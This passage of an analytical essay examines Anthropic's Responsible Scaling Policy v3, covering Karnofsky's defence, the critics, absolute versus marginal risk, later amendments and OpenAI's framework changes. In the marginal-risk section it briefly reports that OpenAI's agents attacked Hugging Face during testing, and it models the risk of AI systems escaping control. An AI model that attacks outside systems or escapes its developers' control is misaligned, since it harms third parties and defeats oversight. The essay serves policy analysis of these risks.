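That adviser was Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of such policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). On the day of the change he published a defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, in which he took significant responsibility for the rewrite and said he had pushed for it for about a year.

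Karnofsky denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a core goal. He had wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test practices that lawmakers could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. METR had already suggested, in its first post on the subject, an escape clause for cases where cautious developers slowed down and others rushed ahead.

Karnofsky now thinks the clause was based on an overestimate of what tests could show. It was written on the assumption that a company would be able to tell the world that the danger was immediate. In practice there is a wide "grey zone", where a company can neither make a good case that the risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic had been in that zone on the risk from biological weapons for more than nine months. Karnofsky argued that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would probably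 seem to be raising a false alarm, though he could imagine situations in which pausing to warn others would be the best option.

He was also concerned about how rigid rules affect a company internally. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". Burdensome rules that achieve little can take up safety researchers' time, tempt staff to follow only the letter of the rules, and turn people against safety work in general.

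He gave examples from Anthropic's experience. The requirement to resist jailbreaks got many busy departments working on the same problem, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same robustness without something very much like the policy. The security requirement increased the company's capacity, but it also concentrated effort on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, and he worries that ordinary security suffered. The requirements for the next level were so daunting that they produced little urgency.

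"It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons," he wrote, but he did not want every change to be hard.

Anthropic's success with jailbreaks supports Karnofsky's case less clearly than he suggests, because the company achieved it under a rule that made the safeguard a condition of release. The Roadmap's goals are explicitly "not hard commitments", though Karnofsky thinks the embarrassment of missing a public target can be enough to motivate the company. Early results are encouraging but limited. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention, but launching a research project is much easier than stopping a hostile state from stealing a model.

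### The critics

For some critics, the main issue was trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The copy on the forum LessWrong quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, as saying he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader asked where he had called it empty beforehand, which was a fair question because he wanted credit for a correct prediction.

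People also disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company would pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. Under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, commenters debated an earlier text in which companies would delay "if needed" until safeguards were ready. One pointed to its discussion of escape clauses. Another thought it would be odd to read an unwritten "unless others do not delay" into the promise. Version 2.2 of the policy included the exception in its seventeenth footnote, but the first sentence of its summary stated the promise without conditions.

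Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, had reviewed an early draft. He told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind what models could do, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). If he is right, the rewrite is evidence about the state of safety research as well as about Anthropic.

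Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the change for GovAI, started with a rather negative view and became more positive. They still had several concerns:

- A pause would have been a credible signal of danger. A Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptably high but justifies release anyway will not cause the same reaction.
- Other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without becoming more transparent.
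- If the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has.
- Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

On balance they accepted Anthropic's reasoning. They thought the company could keep the pause commitment and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add new forms of accountability. They preferred the last option, partly because the escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that it added little risk, even when this was untrue.

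As a fourth option, Anthropic could have kept the old limit as the default and made the exception harder to use, for example by requiring the board and the LTBT to approve it publicly. Version 3.0 requires their approval when marginal risk plays a major role, but it no longer has a general limit for them to override.

Keeping the limit would also have kept the incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, but the new policy has not removed that incentive. Anthropic's duty to obtain a full external review and its promises to delay both depend on its own judgment that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research.

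### Absolute and marginal risk

Suppose a company has released a poorly guarded model, and terrorists have a 2% chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. A second company wants to release a model that is equally capable and poorly guarded. If it were the only such model in the world, it would also create a 2% risk, which is its absolute risk. But terrorists who already have one such model gain little from another, so the second release might raise the total only to 2.1%, making its marginal risk 0.1 percentage points.

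Marginal risk is the change in total risk caused by the second company's decision. Holding the model back would lower the total only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Releasing it would make the world safer if the company used the resulting revenue and influence to lower the total by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example through safety research. An absolute limit would forbid the release even then.

The case for an absolute limit is that every company can reason this way. If five companies each add 0.1 percentage points to the original 2%, each can truthfully call its contribution tiny, while the public faces a 2.5% risk that nobody has promised to reduce. If all six had kept to an absolute limit of 0.5%, none could have released its model without better safeguards. The marginal standard also gets looser whenever the least careful company becomes more careless. Each company may also believe that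 it is the responsible one whose influence the world needs.

The kind of danger matters too. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the least protected model, so a second one adds little. But a rival's carelessness does nothing to stop a company's own model from escaping its control. If two companies each run a 2% risk of this, independently, the chance that at least one model escapes is:

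1 − 0.98² = 3.96%

The second company has added 1.96 points, nearly all of its absolute risk. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, and a rival's poorly guarded model would not have made that attack less harmful. The substitution argument is therefore much weaker for misalignment than for misuse, though a company could still argue that pausing would reduce its influence. Anthropic's rules on marginal risk do not distinguish between misalignment and misuse.

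Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. A reader who prefers an absolute limit can therefore see when Anthropic would have exceeded it, if its assessment is accurate.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, on 2 April, stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it. This was already true, but Anthropic had just dropped its commitment to pause, and readers had asked for clearer wording. In the current text, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances to make its models safer.

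Version 3.1 also redefined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic described the revisions as minor on its website, but wrote in the changelog that this one involved "some substantive changes". In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of AI progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, it added a comparison with the fastest sustained pace it had observed before AI contributed much.

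This makes the threshold harder to cross. Suppose that the effective scale of training (computing power multiplied by efficiency) grew at most ninefold a year before AI tools mattered, and that growth would have slowed to threefold by now if AI tools had not kept it at ninefold. At threefold a year, ninefold growth would take two years, so progress is twice as fast as it would have been, which satisfies the April test. The July test also requires double the old ninefold pace, or 81-fold growth in a year, so the threshold is not crossed.

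Anthropic reasoned that steady progress may not accelerate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That aim is sensible, but raising the threshold also postpones the external reviews and delays that depend on it.

On 29 April, version 3.2 gave the LTBT its powers to approve external reviewers and demand reviews. Until then, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about its choice of reviewers. The change partly addressed GovAI's complaint, published in March, that independent review would happen only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic did not say whether the complaint had influenced the change.

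In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons:

| | February wording | May wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Significantly help an expert-backed team or similar group | Replace one of the world's few leading specialists, from designing the weapon to deploying it |
| How much harm could follow | Far more than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

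Anthropic's new threshold covers less severe harm but requires a more capable model. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work without replacing a missing specialist could have crossed the February threshold but might not cross the new one. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Anthropic treats the shortage of specialists as the main barrier to such weapons, so the new threshold will work well only if that is correct.

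In version 3.4, Anthropic restricted which employees see the full Risk Reports. It also committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version and trying to give a brief reason for each, as it had already done in its previous report.

### OpenAI's changes of April 2025

OpenAI loosened parts of its framework ten months before Anthropic did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 2 dropped persuasion, and OpenAI would instead address manipulation through its rules for how models behave, its ban on using them for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

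Experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another researcher told the magazine that it made sense to handle manipulation through terms of service, because it is hard to test for before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

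Because the EU's Code of Practice lists manipulation as a risk, OpenAI now covers it again in its Frontier Governance Framework. But the framework sets no risk tiers for it, so manipulation has no threshold that could delay a release.

Version 2 also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release. Anthropic's footnote at the time was looser in one respect, because it applied once a rival was about to cross a threshold, whereas OpenAI must wait until the rival has released the model. OpenAI must also stay more protective than that rival. Two companies that followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, but both could lower their safeguards if a careless third company released a dangerous model.

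OpenAI therefore treats marginal risk as grounds for an exception to its ordinary rules, much as Anthropic did before February 2026.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework in August 2026, but three months later it still appeared to be working under the 2025 version. Meanwhile it changed its practice through other documents, such as its guidelines for safety cases and its terms for embedded assessors.

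A good argument for changing practice first is that OpenAI can find out which controls work before it commits to them. Karnofsky complained that Anthropic had fixed some requirements too early in its old policy. But changing practice first makes it harder to hold OpenAI to its word. When Anthropic published version 3.0, critics could compare the old and new texts the same day. OpenAI's reviewers and the officials who oversee it have no new text to examine, so they have responded mainly to its conduct.

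### What outsiders could do beforehand

Neither company needed an outsider's permission for its changes. Anthropic's board had to consult the LTBT on version 3.0, but the changelog omits the trust's advice, so readers cannot tell whether the trust objected. METR's Painter saw a draft early enough to influence it, but his published remark does not show whether he did.

Regulators had an even smaller role. When OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, neither the EU's duties for developers nor California's SB 53 had taken effect. SB 53 was in force by the time Anthropic published version 3.0, but it lets a company justify a change after making it.

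Even that duty may not have applied. Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as GovAI notes, so it could probably drop its limit on absolute risk without amending the document that SB 53 covers. OpenAI now has a similar arrangement, so it may be able to finish rewriting the Preparedness Framework without having to give California an explanation under SB 53.
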